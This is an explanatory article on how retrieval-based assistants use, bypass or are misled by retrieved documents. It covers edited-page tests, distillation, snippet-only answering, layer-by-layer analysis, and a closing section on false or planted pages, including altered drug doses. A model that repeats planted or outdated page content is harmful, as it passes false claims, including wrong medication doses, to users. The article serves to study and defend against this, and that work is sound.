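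Filtering removes unsuitable passages before the model answers. In the study by Cao and colleagues, asking a model to pick out the relevant passages did not improve robustness. Filtering by recorded facts, such as the edition or date, works better where those records exist. With a version filter, the system of Huwiler and colleagues answered all 20 version-specific questions correctly, up from 11. With so few questions, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 14% (at 95% confidence). The filter also depends on someone labelling each edition correctly and on the system working out which edition the customer means.

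A deployer can also check whether the passages are sufficient before the model writes anything. The small checker that Chen and colleagues built takes 36.5 milliseconds per question. When given a sufficient and an insufficient set of passages, it scored the sufficient one higher 83.7% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. That is accurate enough to trigger another search or a handover in many cases, but it misjudges about one pair in six. It also can't detect an exception that the passages never mention. The shop's staff know which rules have exceptions, so they can write test questions for each rule and its exception, and check in the logs whether both passages reached the prompt.

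## Testing whether the answer depends on the passage

To find out whether a correct answer came from the passage or from stored knowledge, testers change the passage and ask again.

### Changing one fact

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) describe a careful version of this test in *Better Answers, Weaker Evidence Control*. They applied it to scientific papers, but the steps are the same for a help page.

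The tester starts with a question and a page that answers it, such as "How many days do I have to return a jacket?" and a page that gives a limit of 14 days. The tester then changes the words that determine the answer, for example by replacing "14 days" with "23 days". The new value should be plausible but hard to guess. If the tester chose 30 days, a model could answer "30" from stored knowledge and appear to have used the page.

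Next, the tester updates everything on the page that depends on the changed fact. For example, if the page says that a jacket arriving on 1 June has to go back by 15 June, the tester changes the return date to 24 June. Otherwise the page would contradict itself, and part of the text would still support the answer "14". The tester leaves the question and the rest of the page unchanged, then asks the question in two separate sessions, once with each version of the page.

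A model that relies on the page answers "14 days" the first time and "23 days" the second. If it answers "14 days" both times, it has kept its answer although the page now supports a different one, which Xu and colleagues call evidence bypass. A changed answer is not conclusive either, since some models react to any change in the text. The researchers therefore added three control versions:

| Version of the page | Correct answer | What a wrong answer suggests |
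|---|---|---|
| Edited fact: 23 days | 23 days | "14 days" is evidence bypass |
| Paraphrase: "two weeks from delivery" | 14 days | The model reacts to wording |
| Irrelevant insertion: extra paragraphs about gift cards | 14 days | Extra text distracts the model |
| Deletion: no rule and no example | None, so the model should abstain | "14 days" comes from stored knowledge or a guess |

Two measures summarise the results for the edited pages:

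counterfactual accuracy = P(new answer on the edited page)

bypass = P(original answer on the edited page | correct answer on the original page)

Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly with the original pages. With the edited pages, it gives the new answer to 70 of the 100 questions, so its counterfactual accuracy is 70%. It keeps the original answer to 8 of the 80 it had answered correctly, so its bypass rate is 10%. It gives some other answer or none to the remaining 22 questions, so a low bypass rate alone doesn't prove that a model uses the pages correctly.

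The edits need checking too. In *Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking* (2026), people inspected 100 pieces of evidence that the researchers had altered with the help of GPT-4o, and only 88 were judged to match their new labels. With edits like these, a model that read every page perfectly could appear to fail 12 times in 100, so the test couldn't show whether a model meets a 1% limit. Xu and colleagues had people review every test pair before any model saw it and discarded the ambiguous ones.

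### Why an accuracy test cannot replace it

A program that stores the correct answers to 300 questions and ignores any page it receives would score 100% on a test made of those questions and their correct pages, the same as a perfect reader. Xu and colleagues prove a general version of this for training data. If each question comes with only one document, then for every model that uses the documents, there is another that uses only the questions and gives identical answers on that data. The same argument applies to test questions, and adding more of them doesn't help as long as each has a single page.

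Asking each question twice, with passages that support different answers, helps test whether a program uses the passage. A program that ignores the passage gives the same answer both times, so it can be right at most once. Its accuracy over such pairs can't exceed 50%, or 1/K if each question comes with K passages that support K different answers.

A simpler check is to remove the passage and ask again. *Evidence Sufficiency and Model Comparisons in MexRegQA* (2026) tested ten models this way on 98 questions about Mexican regulations. The models answered 97% to 100% correctly with the passage and 16% to 36% without it, so most of the correct answers must have depended on it. But this check doesn't show whether the passage mattered when a model answers correctly both times. It also mostly covers questions the model can't answer correctly on its own, while a shop needs to know what happens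 when the passage contradicts a firm answer the model already has.

*MemoReason* (2026) tests models on real documents and on fictitious versions of them. When the answer they had to extract differed between the two versions, all nine models did worse on the fictitious one, six of them significantly. *MemoReason* notes that this doesn't prove the models copied the real answer from memory, because a model can do worse on unfamiliar material for other reasons.

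Studying the logs of failed answers isn't enough either. *What Would Fix This RAG Failure?* (2026) tried to correct wrong answers by adding supporting text, deleting other text, or both. What the researchers could observe about a failure didn't always show which change would correct it.

### Two early results that seem to conflict

Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, used a simpler edit. Their software replaced the answer in a passage with another name, date or number. One passage then stated that the United States declared war on Taiwan in 1917, and the model still answered that the country had fought Germany. The researchers counted only questions that the model had answered correctly with the original passage, and calculated a memorisation ratio:

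M = p_original / (p_original + p_substitute)

The ratio M counts only original and substitute answers, so it can be higher than the bypass rate. If a model gives the original answer 20% of the time, the substitute 50% and something else 30%, the bypass rate is 20% but M is 0.2/(0.2 + 0.5), or 29%.

Models trained on Natural Questions, the set of search queries that Lewis and colleagues also used, kept the original answer up to 20% of the time, compared with up to 75% for models trained on questions about news articles. On familiar questions, the memorisation ratio rose from under 15% to at least 50% as the models grew from 60 million to 11 billion parameters. This suggested that the problem would get worse with larger models.

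Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, found nearly the opposite. They asked each model a question without documents and had it write its answer with supporting background. ChatGPT then wrote a fluent passage supporting a different answer. When given only two such passages, ChatGPT kept its stored answer 3.7% of the time, GPT-4 8.9% and Google's PaLM 2 15.8%, excluding replies of "uncertain". The researchers examined 50 cases in which models had kept the stored answer, and in 34 of them the passage was ambiguous, the new answer defied common sense or the question hinted at the old one.

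Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, attributes the difference to coherence. Swapping a name leaves clues to the old answer elsewhere in the passage, while a newly written passage has none. Jeripity Venkata acknowledges not having tested this explanation, but Xie and colleagues had already tried both kinds of passage on the same models. ChatGPT, GPT-4 and PaLM 2 mostly kept their stored answers after a word swap, but switched to the new answer when the passage was fluent. In one word-swap example, the passage described London as the capital of the USA and the home of the Washington Monument, and ChatGPT answered "Washington D.C." These results are good evidence that coherence matters, although the fluent passages also argued for the new answer at greater length.

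Coherence can't explain all of the stubbornness that Longpre and colleagues found. With the same kind of word swap, their standard model had a memorisation ratio of 29.5% on questions from its own training data and only 1.5% on questions whose answers did not occur there. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022), which used more plausible substitutes, also found a lower ratio for unseen answers. Longpre and colleagues had trained their models on the very task they then tested, so the models had memorised many of the answers. The models also learned to ignore passages more often if the passages in training were of poor quality. (Jeripity Venkata summarises their result as models ignoring the document 47% of the time, which matches neither of the two maximums that they report, 20% and 75%.)

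Another result from Xie and colleagues may matter more for a shop. When they gave GPT-4 two passages that contradicted its stored answer and one that supported it, GPT-4 kept the stored answer 50.3% of the time. If a model already tends to answer 30 days, one forgotten page with the 30-day rule could therefore often lead it to give that answer, even if two newer pages give the right rule.

### The effect of instructions and earlier answers

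Jeripity Venkata's own experiments used more recent models and 450 factual questions, mostly about films, books and the people who made them. For each question, the model received one sentence containing a false answer, such as the wrong director. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the false answer 99.1% of the time, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 98.4% and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash 97.6%.

In a second version, the model first answered the question from memory and then received the sentence in the next turn, introduced as a new source that disagreed. Claude switched its answer 85.1% of the time, GPT-5.5 84.0%, and the open model DeepSeek V3 only 53.4%. Claude switched less often on questions about well-known subjects (71.7%) than on those about obscure ones (95.3%). The shop's assistant could be in this position if it answers a general question about returns without searching and retrieves the refund page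 only after a follow-up question.

Instructions had the largest effect. When told to use only the document, all five models followed it every time on 100 of the questions. When told to use their own knowledge instead, GPT-5.5 followed it 6.1% of the time, Claude 7.6% and DeepSeek 70.8%. An instruction such as "answer only from the passages below" is therefore worth including. But by the rule of three, 100 tests without a failure are consistent with a failure rate of up to about 3%, and the test documents were single sentences about film directors, which are much simpler than a page of refund rules.

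A model also has little reason to distrust a document about film trivia. In *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026), Claude Sonnet had to report the claims in documents written in an official style. It reported conflicting claims faithfully only 66.7% of the time when asked directly, and 10.3% of the time when it reasoned step by step first. It often treated the source as a parody or a thought experiment.

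*Faithfulness vs. Safety* (2026) found the opposite on medical questions. Models largely followed evidence that the researchers had altered to be unsafe or absurd, and leading commercial models did so about as much as small open ones. A high score on the edited-page test therefore has a drawback, since a model that follows every edit will also follow a false page. Zhou and colleagues measure this by making the same kind of edit for questions that a model can already answer correctly. A later section covers false documents.

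It is also unclear how often models resist real documents in this way. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (Augenstein, 2025) reports that artificial test data exaggerate how often models reject a passage, and that conflicts are rare among documents that a search actually returns. But even rare conflicts matter for safety, as the worked example showed. Augenstein's group also found that passages changed a model's answer less easily for facts that change over time than for facts that never change. Refund periods and drug recommendations can both change over time.

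### Better answers, weaker reading

A model can become more accurate while depending less on its documents. Xu and colleagues showed this with distillation, a common way to make small, cheap models, in which a "student" model learns from a larger "teacher". In the on-policy version they studied, the student writes an answer, and the teacher gives its probabilities for each next word. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

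The student was Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, and the teacher had about 30 billion. They answered questions about research papers from a collection called QASPER. All figures are percentages, and the last column shows a modified method that Xu and colleagues propose:

| Measure | Before distillation | Standard distillation | Paired training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, original document | 49.0 | 52.4 | 51.9 |
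| Accuracy, paraphrase | 48.7 | 51.9 | 51.6 |
| Counterfactual accuracy | 44.5 | 39.2 | 42.7 |
| Bypass | 20.1 | 35.8 | 25.9 |
| Correct abstention after deletion | 22.0 | 14.4 | 19.1 |
| Claims that the document supports | 69.8 | 57.0 | 65.4 |

Standard distillation raised accuracy by 3.4 points but lowered it by 5.3 points on the edited documents. An ordinary test would have shown only the improvement. Each bypass rate covers only the questions that the model in that column got right, so the rates refer to slightly different sets of questions, but this difference is too small to explain the increase. Per 1,000 questions, the student kept a correct answer that the edit had made outdated about 98 times before distillation and about 188 times after.

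In the controls, the student handled paraphrases almost as well as the originals, so changes in wording were not the problem. It did worse when the decisive evidence was changed or removed. The pattern was the same on a second collection, PeerQA, where accuracy rose 2.1 points and counterfactual accuracy fell 2.6.

Xu and colleagues illustrate how this can happen with a model that uses two numbers. The first, u, is the student's existing preference for the original answer, and the second, v, is the influence of the document. The original answer scores u + v with the original document and u − v with the edited one. The logistic function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns each score into a probability.

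Suppose u is 1 and v is 2. The student gives the original answer with probability σ(3), or 95%, when it is correct, and σ(−1), or 27%, when the document has changed. If training raises u to 3 while v stays at 2, these probabilities rise to 99% and 73%. Training on original documents rewards only a larger sum u + v, so it can't distinguish a student that follows the document more closely from one that favors the original answer regardless of the document.

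The student's measured behaviour is consistent with this. The researchers sorted the questions by how strongly the student had favoured the original answer before distillation, when it was not given the document. Distillation raised bypass from 12% to 17% in the quarter of questions with the weakest preference, and from 29% to 49% in the quarter with the strongest. Testers who want to find failures should therefore start with questions that the model answers confidently without a document.

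### Training on pairs of documents

Since one document per question leaves the cause of a correct answer open, Xu and colleagues trained the student on both versions of each document. They added a penalty to the distillation:

L = [m − s(14 | page 14) + s(23 | page 14)]₊ + [m − s(23 | page 23) + s(14 | page 23)]₊

The notation is adapted to the shop example. The score s is the average log probability the student gives the words of an answer, m is a small margin (0.2 in the experiments), and []₊ means negative values count as zero. The penalty is zero only if the student scores "14" at least m higher than "23" when it has the 14-day page, and "23" at least m higher than "14" when it has the 23-day page. A student that ignores the page gives each answer the same score both times, so it can't meet both conditions.

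This method kept most of the gain in accuracy and recovered 66% of the loss in counterfactual accuracy (last column of the table). Across both collections and two sizes of student, it recovered 54% to 66%. Bypass was still 25.9%, compared with 20.1% before any distillation. Adding the edited documents without the penalty cut bypass to 27.2%, but counterfactual accuracy fell slightly, to 38.5%, so the student had learned to drop the old answer without finding the new one.

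When Longpre and colleagues added passages with swapped answers to their training data, the memorisation ratio on training questions fell from 29.5% to 2.6%. Accuracy on unaltered questions with unfamiliar answers rose by 7.1 points.

The student models in Xu and colleagues' experiment had 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, and even the larger one got about half the original questions wrong. The bypass rate of 35.8% is not an estimate for the much larger models behind leading commercial assistants. But the experiment shows that a model can score higher on accuracy while making less use of documents, so a shop that switches to a cheaper distilled model can't rely on the supplier's accuracy figures to judge how well the model uses documents.

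### Leading models with the right pages

In *VELD-QA*, Sourati, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested nine models, including some of the strongest of autumn 2026, on questions about long PDFs such as reports and manuals. Using unedited documents, they compared the models' answers when given only the pages containing the evidence, which they call gold pages, with the models' answers when given the three pages a search ranked highest.

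Without any document, no model scored above 21.4%, so stored knowledge helped little. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 81.7% with the gold pages and 74.9% with the three retrieved pages. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 80.2% and 72.5%. Gemini 2.5 Pro, an older model, fell further, from 74.0% to 59.4%.

A drop like this can occur because the search missed a page or because the model used the pages badly. To separate these causes, Sourati and colleagues looked at the 886 non-chart questions for which all the gold pages were among the three retrieved. On these, two Claude models and GPT-6 Astra scored only 1.9 to 4.2 points lower than with the gold pages alone, while Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 19.9 points lower and Gemini 2.5 Flash 25.9. In 87% of these Gemini errors, the model cited the correct page but took the wrong value from it.

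For the strongest models, most of the loss came from the search, while the two Gemini models also lost accuracy because of a few surrounding pages. A deployer can't assume that one model will use complete evidence as well as another. A correct citation doesn't protect the customer from this error, because the link under the wrong number would still lead to the right page.

Even the best model lost almost a fifth of the marks when given only the right pages. Many of the questions involved charts and dense tables, which are harder to read than most help pages. Giving GPT-5.4 a text version of the tables along with the page images raised its accuracy on table questions by 13.2 points. A shop whose refund periods are in an image of a table could cheaply add a text version.

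VELD-QA measures whether models read documents correctly, but its documents seldom contradict a model's stored knowledge. A model could do well on it and still answer "30 days" when the refund page says 14.

### Running the test on a deployed system

The shop can copy its help pages into a separate index, edit the rules there and question the full assistant, with its usual instructions and search. Staff should check the log to confirm that the edited passage reached the prompt, because otherwise a search failure will look as if the model ignored the passage. Some tests should ask the question after the assistant has already given an answer in the same conversation, and some should leave an outdated page in the index.

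Repeated edits of one rule are not independent tests, so a small shop may have too few rules to show that the bypass rate is very low. If it has 60 separate rules, edits one fact in each and finds no bypass, the upper limit on the bypass rate is about 5% (3/60).

An operator of a web search assistant can't edit other people's websites, but can change what the model receives. *Rethinking the Reranker* (2026) describes a version of the test that needs no rewriting. The software records which documents the model cited, removes them and asks the question again, then asks once more with only those documents in the prompt. If the answer stays the same without the cited documents, the model may have used stored knowledge, or another retrieved page may contain the same fact, so the tester has to read the remaining pages to tell which.

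## Why models set aside evidence they have been given

A test with edited pages shows how often a model keeps its old answer, but the remedy depends on why it does so. A search assistant may not have opened the page that would have corrected it, or it may have had the whole page in its prompt and still given the old answer. Walters and colleagues studied both problems in *Retrieved but Not Read*, using facts that changed after the models' training ended.

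### Facts that changed after training

The researchers collected 225 facts that changed after 16 February 2026, the latest training cutoff any developer had reported. They cover new clauses in drug labels (62), company finances (52), athlete transfers (47), deaths (43), changes of senior executives (13) and new cancer-risk classifications for chemicals (8). Each fact has an outdated value and a current one, so a stale answer is easy to recognise. Models could rarely work out the current value without searching. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna did so for 24 of 103 open questions.

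An open question might be which club the footballer Bernardo Silva plays for. In a claim check, the model had to judge whether a statement containing either the old or the new value was accurate. In a fact-sheet check, it had to find one outdated line among several true ones. Every prompt included the date, and most allowed the model to reply that it could not verify the answer.

In the deployed setting, Luna used OpenAI's own web search. This shows how a real product behaves, but live results change and other companies' models can't use the same tool. For the frozen setting, the researchers therefore saved ten search results per fact and offered the same ten to Luna and six configurations of open models. Each result had a title, an address and a snippet (the short extract that appears under a link), and the models could open the page itself. The ten always included a page with the current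 value, which the researchers added if the search engine had not ranked it.

Search helped every model. With frozen search results, accuracy on claim checks rose by 27.0 points for qwen3-8b, the smallest model, and by 42.1 points for gpt-oss-120b. With live search, Luna's accuracy on these checks rose from 55.7% to 97.5%. On open questions with frozen results, the models were right 85.8% to 95.4% of the time, excluding replies in which they declined to answer.

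Citations rarely contradicted the answer in the better models. Under frozen retrieval, this happened in 1.0% of Luna's graded answers and 1.8% of GLM-5.3-Flash's, compared with 9.4% of qwen3-8b's. Walters and colleagues call these citations unfaithful. In a broader sense of the word, a citation is also unfaithful if the model did not get its answer from the cited source.

These are large gains on cases that are hard because stored knowledge is out of date for nearly every question. Even so, Luna with live search got 13 of the 201 open questions it answered wrong, or about 6.5%, which is far above the 1% limit in the shop's example.

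### Answering from snippets

The model Luna wrongly confirmed that Alex Chriss was still PayPal's chief executive, without opening a page. It searched only PayPal's own site and included Chriss's name in the query, so it was likely to find pages from his time in the job, and the article it cited was outdated. Luna stopped before reading the news of a successor, rather than reading it and rejecting it.

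In live search, Luna answered 53.6% of the prompts it searched for without opening a page. Under frozen retrieval, the share ranged from 2.6% for gpt-oss-120b to 76.0% for qwen3-8b. Across all the models, answers from snippets alone were stale 6.4% of the time (87 of 1,366), compared with 1.3% (8 of 632) when the model cited a page it had opened. The gap was widest in sports, where the open models' answers were stale 20.2% of the time from snippets alone and 2.1% when they cited a page they had opened.

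These figures are correlations, because the models decided when to open a page. The weakest model skipped pages most often, so part of the gap may be due to differences in ability rather than skipped pages. Models that open pages can also still give contradicting citations. The model gpt-oss-120b almost always opened a page, yet 3.6% of its answers had a contradicting citation, more than three times Luna's rate with the same search results.

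Snippets can also cause the error. For the 47 sports facts, the snippets contained the player's current club in 34 cases and the former club in 33, so both clubs appeared for at least 20 players. A model that names the old club may be repeating an old snippet rather than relying on stored knowledge. For drug labels, the snippets contained the new clause for only 5 of 62 facts, so the model usually had to open the label to find it.

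The search tool seems to affect how much a model reads. Luna skipped pages in 53.6% of episodes with OpenAI's tool but in 9.9% under frozen retrieval. The two settings differ in several ways, including the number of results, so the cause is unclear. Luna is the lightest of OpenAI's three GPT-5.6 models, and larger ones may read more.

### With the whole page in the prompt

The endorsement rates set beside the worked example came from an experiment in which Walters and colleagues controlled what evidence each model received about an athlete's club. They also tested the models with no evidence at all, which gives a baseline for the other two conditions:

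| Evidence supplied | gemma-4-31b | gpt-oss-20b | qwen3-8b |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25 of 50 | 5 of 30 | 1 of 50 |
| Ten search results, which the model could open | 14 of 50 | 11 of 47 | 16 of 49 |
| The athlete's Wikipedia page in the prompt | 0 of 50 | 1 of 50 | 8 of 49 |

This evidence is causal because the researchers controlled whether a model got the page. In all 14 of its failures with search results, gemma-4-31b had not opened any pages. Giving qwen3-8b the page removed only half the problem. Asking it to cite its sources did not help, and it endorsed 12 of 49 claims when asked to do so.

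Retrieval can also introduce errors that the model would not otherwise have made. In the first row of the table, qwen3-8b endorsed only one outdated claim when it had no evidence, so it must have rejected the others or declined to judge them. When given search results, it endorsed 16, possibly because the snippets mentioned old clubs.

What a model is asked to do also affects whether it uses the evidence. When asked for sources for a fact sheet, gpt-oss-120b failed to flag the outdated line in 29 of 44 sheets, and Luna failed in 10 of 81. A support agent gives an assistant a similar task by pasting in a draft reply and asking for links to the help pages.

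A few words in a prompt can change whether a model follows the text it was given or what it learned in training. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, gave 31 open models false statements, such as that London is the capital of Poland, and then asked for the capital. In a plain question-and-answer format, Qwen3-14B preferred the real capital 0% of the time, but this rose to 95% when the researchers changed only the wording, ending the prompt with "Of course, the capital of [country] is".

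This test was artificial because the models completed raw text rather than answering a user in a chat. A shop should still test questions that presuppose the old rule, such as "I have 30 days to return this, right?" Fouilhé and colleagues also found that larger models tended to rely more on memorised answers, but this is a correlation across models and it varied between model families. All 31 models followed the text more often when a fluent passage replaced the bare false statement, with a median increase of 19 points.

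### Reading a model layer by layer

A language model processes text in a stack of layers, several dozen in many current models. For each word or word fragment, it keeps a long list of numbers, called the hidden state, which every layer updates. After the last layer, a fixed matrix converts the hidden state into a score for every word or fragment in the vocabulary. The higher the score, the more likely the model is to produce that word or fragment next.

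The logit lens applies that final conversion early:

scores at layer ℓ = W · norm(h at layer ℓ)

Here h is the hidden state, norm rescales it, and W is the matrix the model uses after its last layer. If "Barcelona" has the highest score at layer 30, the hidden state there already resembles one that would produce "Barcelona". The blogger nostalgebraist introduced the method in 2020 in *interpreting GPT* and warned that it shows only some of what happens inside the model.

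A newer variant, the Jacobian lens, accounts for how earlier layers may encode information differently from the last one. Anthropic researchers describe it in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). They estimate how a small change at one layer would affect the final layer, average this over a thousand prompts, and apply the result to h before the conversion. They call the lens imperfect, partly because it works with individual word fragments, while many concepts need several.

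Walters and colleagues used both lenses on prompts about athletes who had changed clubs. One prompt stated that the footballer Anthony Gordon played for Newcastle United, listed three true facts about him and ended with "Anthony Gordon plays for". A second prompt added his current Wikipedia page, which lists his club as Barcelona. They compared the two clubs' scores at each layer.

When qwen3-8b gave the wrong answer despite the page, the new club typically ranked above the old one early in the upper layers, and the old club overtook it in the last few layers. The same happened in gpt-oss-20b. In gemma-4-31b, the old club rose first and stayed ahead. The next table shows how much the page changed each club's logit-lens score, averaged over the upper third of the layers. The scores are comparable only within a model.

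| Model | Final answer | Cases | New club's score | Old club's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gemma-4-31b | New club | 62 | +19.03 | −21.19 |
| gemma-4-31b | Old club | 9 | +5.67 | −0.48 |
| gpt-oss-20b | New club | 23 | +2.34 | −2.39 |
| gpt-oss-20b | Old club | 34 | +0.92 | −0.81 |
| qwen3-8b | New club | 40 | +9.46 | −7.39 |
| qwen3-8b | Old club | 13 | +3.42 | −2.41 |

The page raised the new club's score even when the model still named the old club. In those cases, its effect was too weak to change the answer, and it was especially weak at lowering the old club's score.

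The two prompts differ only in the page, so the page caused these changes in the scores. The evidence that the late crossover causes the wrong answer is only correlational, and Walters and colleagues point out that they did not intervene in the model to test this. The lenses are also approximate. Near the last layer, their readings matched the model's own answer in about 85% of cases.

Another reason for caution is that the prompt itself includes the outdated claim about the club, so the old answer need not come from stored knowledge. With such prompts, gpt-oss-20b repeated the old club in 34 of 57 cases, although it had endorsed only one outdated claim in 50 when it had to judge the claim against the page. The setup is more like a prompt containing both last year's and this year's refund pages than one containing only the correct page.

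The logit lens can also miss information that matters. In *What LLMs Do in the Shadows*, Kuleshova, Volodichev and colleagues (2026) isolated the part of the hidden state that least affects word scores, which the lens therefore hardly registers. When they shuffled this part between positions in the text in four consecutive layers of Qwen3-8B, the share of cases in which the model preferred the passage's answer to the real-world one fell from 88% to 22%. Its accuracy on factual questions without a passage barely changed.

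As a control, the researchers shuffled another part of the hidden state, chosen to do equal damage to the model's general language ability, and the model still preferred the passage's answer in 81% of cases. This is causal evidence that Qwen3-8B needs the nearly invisible part to use a passage. The effect was weaker in Llama-3.1-8B, where the preference fell from 83% to 65%. A lens reading can therefore show that an answer gained or lost support without showing why.

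### Parts that copy and parts that recall

Researchers have looked for the cause in the two main components of a model's layers. Attention heads bring information from earlier positions in the text to the current one, and some copy words such as "14" from a passage. Feed-forward networks process each position separately, and many researchers regard them as the main store of learned facts.

Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, gave models a false statement, such as that Rome is the capital of France, and asked for the capital. They identified context heads, attention heads that retrieve the answer from the text, and memory heads, which recall the answer learned in training. When they disabled selected memory heads, the share of answers taken from the text rose from 50.3% to 88.8%, averaged over eight models. This is causal evidence that these heads affect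 which answer a model gives, but it comes from older models and one-sentence documents about capitals.

Later work showed that heads can switch between these roles. In *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, Li, Chen and Tong (2025) disabled individual heads in Google's Gemma-2b. Disabling one head made the answer from the text 13 percentage points more likely when the conflict was a single false sentence, but 17 points less likely when it was a fluent paragraph. Two of the four most influential heads reversed like this. Disabling more heads at once could undo part of the benefit. When the model was given a false passage, disabling the top three heads raised the probability of its stored answer from 3% to 24%, but disabling the top ten raised it only to 14%.

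*ReDeEP* (Sun, Zang et al., 2024) examined errors in longer answers from Llama-2-7B, a model from 2023. One score tracks use of the retrieved text by measuring how closely a generated word matches the part of the text that an attention head focuses on. Another tracks the addition of stored knowledge, using the logit lens to measure how much a feed-forward network changes the predicted words. Of the model's 1,024 attention heads, 1,006 had higher text-use scores in truthful answers than in answers with unsupported or contradictory statements. The later feed-forward networks had higher stored-knowledge scores in answers with such statements.

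These comparisons are correlational, so Sun and colleagues then intervened by adding noise to the copying heads and amplifying the feed-forward networks they suspected. This made truthful answers less likely, and the effect was larger than when they disturbed other components. The experiment shows that interfering with these parts can damage a good answer, but not that ordinary errors begin there.

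Their analysis also suggests that the model more often lost information its attention heads had found than failed to attend to the right text. That fits the pattern in qwen3-8b, where the new club led at first and then fell behind, although the two studies used different models and tasks.

In activation patching, a common causal method, researchers copy an internal value from one run of a model into another and check whether the output changes. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) presents it as a way to make definitive causal claims. *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026) treats a successful patch as evidence that a component contributes in one particular setup, not as a full explanation of the model. The narrower reading is safer for a safety case because attention heads change roles.

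### Remedies for each cause

If the model doesn't open pages, the operator's software can fetch the most relevant ones and put their text into the prompt, as the shop's fixed pipeline does with its help pages, or hold back an answer until the model has opened at least one source. The experiment with athletes' pages is direct evidence for this remedy. But it found no failures in only 50 tests, so the true failure rate could still be as high as about 6%. The researchers had also already picked the right page, and an athlete's page usually gives the current club in its first line, whereas a drug label can run to many sections. Fetching full pages also makes each answer slower and more expensive.

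A model that has read the page may still need a reminder of the task. In a search assistant, the question comes first and several long pages may follow it. Walters and colleagues reran 157 failed fact-sheet checks, repeating the full prompt after each opened page. This corrected 41 (26.1%). The share corrected ranged from 1 of 22 for gemma-4-31b to 4 of 7 for the same model with its reasoning mode on.

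The change is easy to try, but the rerun covered only failures, so it can't show whether repeating the question would turn correct answers into wrong ones. A few of the failures might also have disappeared on any second attempt. An operator should run both versions on the full set of test questions.

Changing the inside of the model is possible only for operators who have access to its weights, which rules out most customers of commercial assistants. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *ParamMute*, found that some middle-to-late feed-forward networks in Llama-3-8B were more active in answers that contradicted the passage. They switched off eight of these networks and, in the full method, also trained the model to prefer the passage. The test used questions on which the passage was right and the model's stored answer was wrong:

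| Version | Gave the passage's answer | Gave the stored answer |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 63.4% | 10.9% |
| Networks off, no extra training | 68.6% | 6.3% |
| Extra training, networks on | 69.5% | 7.0% |
| Both | 69.5% | 6.2% |

Either change alone achieved most of the improvement. Combining the training with switching off randomly chosen networks left the model giving the stored answer in 7.2% of conflicts, so the choice of networks made a difference of only about one percentage point. Even with the full method, the model gave the stored answer in about one in 16 conflicts.

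Switching off the networks also made the model worse at predicting correct answers. Huang and colleagues measured perplexity, which is higher when the model gives the correct answer a lower probability. Without a document, switching off the networks raised perplexity from 28 to 262. With a document, perplexity rose from 7 to 47 and fell to 1.6 only after the extra training. An assistant modified in this way should probably not answer when the search finds nothing.

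Interventions can also work less well on real cases than on artificial ones. *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) used patching on contradictions within a model's stored knowledge, not on conflicts between that knowledge and a passage. In OPT-2.7B, patching changed the answer in 66.5% of artificial cases but only 30.3% of real ones.

A less invasive way to use the same research is to flag suspicious answers for a person to check. The detector that Sun and colleagues built for Llama-2-7B gave a faulty answer a higher risk score than a sound one about 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. These scores could help staff decide which answers to read first, but the detector misses too many faulty answers to approve them without human review.

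Developers can instead train models to depend more on documents. Xu and colleagues, for example, used paired training to reduce evidence bypass after distillation. *Search From the Start* (2026) builds search into the initial training. In one test, researchers changed retrieved evidence to support a plausible but false value, such as 1889 instead of 1879 for Albert Einstein's birth year, and measured how far the model's preference moved. The results suggest that the model relies more on what it retrieves.

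Such a model will also follow a false page more readily, and stricter instructions can have the same effect. In an example from Zhou and colleagues, a model given a false document kept the correct answer, the video game series *Tomb Raider*, when mildly instructed to use the evidence, but switched to the planted answer, *Uncharted*, when the instruction was strict.

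## When the retrieved document is wrong, outdated or planted

If the employee who updates the shop's refund page types "41 days" instead of "14 days", a model that does well on the edited-page test will repeat the error to every customer, just as it would repeat an outdated page. On the open web, some people also publish false pages on purpose.

### How often a false document wins

A model can resist a bad document if it already knows the right answer and keeps to it. *ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) measured how often this happens, using 1,294 questions in six fields. Each question came with a page containing the answer, which the researchers then changed by varying amounts.

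The 249 drug questions came from UpToDate, and each had an answer in milligrams. The researchers replaced the correct dose with ten false ones, from a tenth of the true value to ten times as much. One question asked for the maximum daily dose of olanzapine for agitation, which is 30 mg. Without a page, OpenAI's GPT-4o answered 20 mg. With the true page, it answered 30 mg. It did not adopt the false dose when the page gave 300 mg, but it did when the page gave 45 mg. Across the test, models adopted a false value less often the further it was from the truth, so a model could repeat a plausible error like the shop's "41 days".

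Across all six fields, when the model's own answer was right and the page was wrong, GPT-4o adopted the false answer 60.8% of the time and Anthropic's Claude Opus did so 31.3% of the time. When only the page was right, the two models followed it almost equally often (90.3% and 90.1%), so Claude Opus resisted false pages better without making less use of correct ones.

Models were also less likely to follow the page when they were more confident in the answer they gave without it. Wu and colleagues measured this confidence as the average probability that a model gave to the words of that answer. For each rise of 10 percentage points, the model became 1 to 4.5 points less likely to follow the page, depending on the field.

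These models are now old, and the researchers deliberately used far more false pages than a real search would return. The figures show what happens when a page is wrong, not how often a deployed system fails. Correct pages raised GPT-4o's accuracy on the drug questions from 57.8% to 86.3%.

### One false statement and two instructions

In October 2026, Zhou and colleagues published the results of RAG-Stress for fifteen newer systems. They changed one statement in a passage so that it supported a particular wrong answer, and counted only questions that the system had answered correctly without documents:

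misleading rate = (questions on which the system switches to the planted answer) / (questions it answered correctly without documents)

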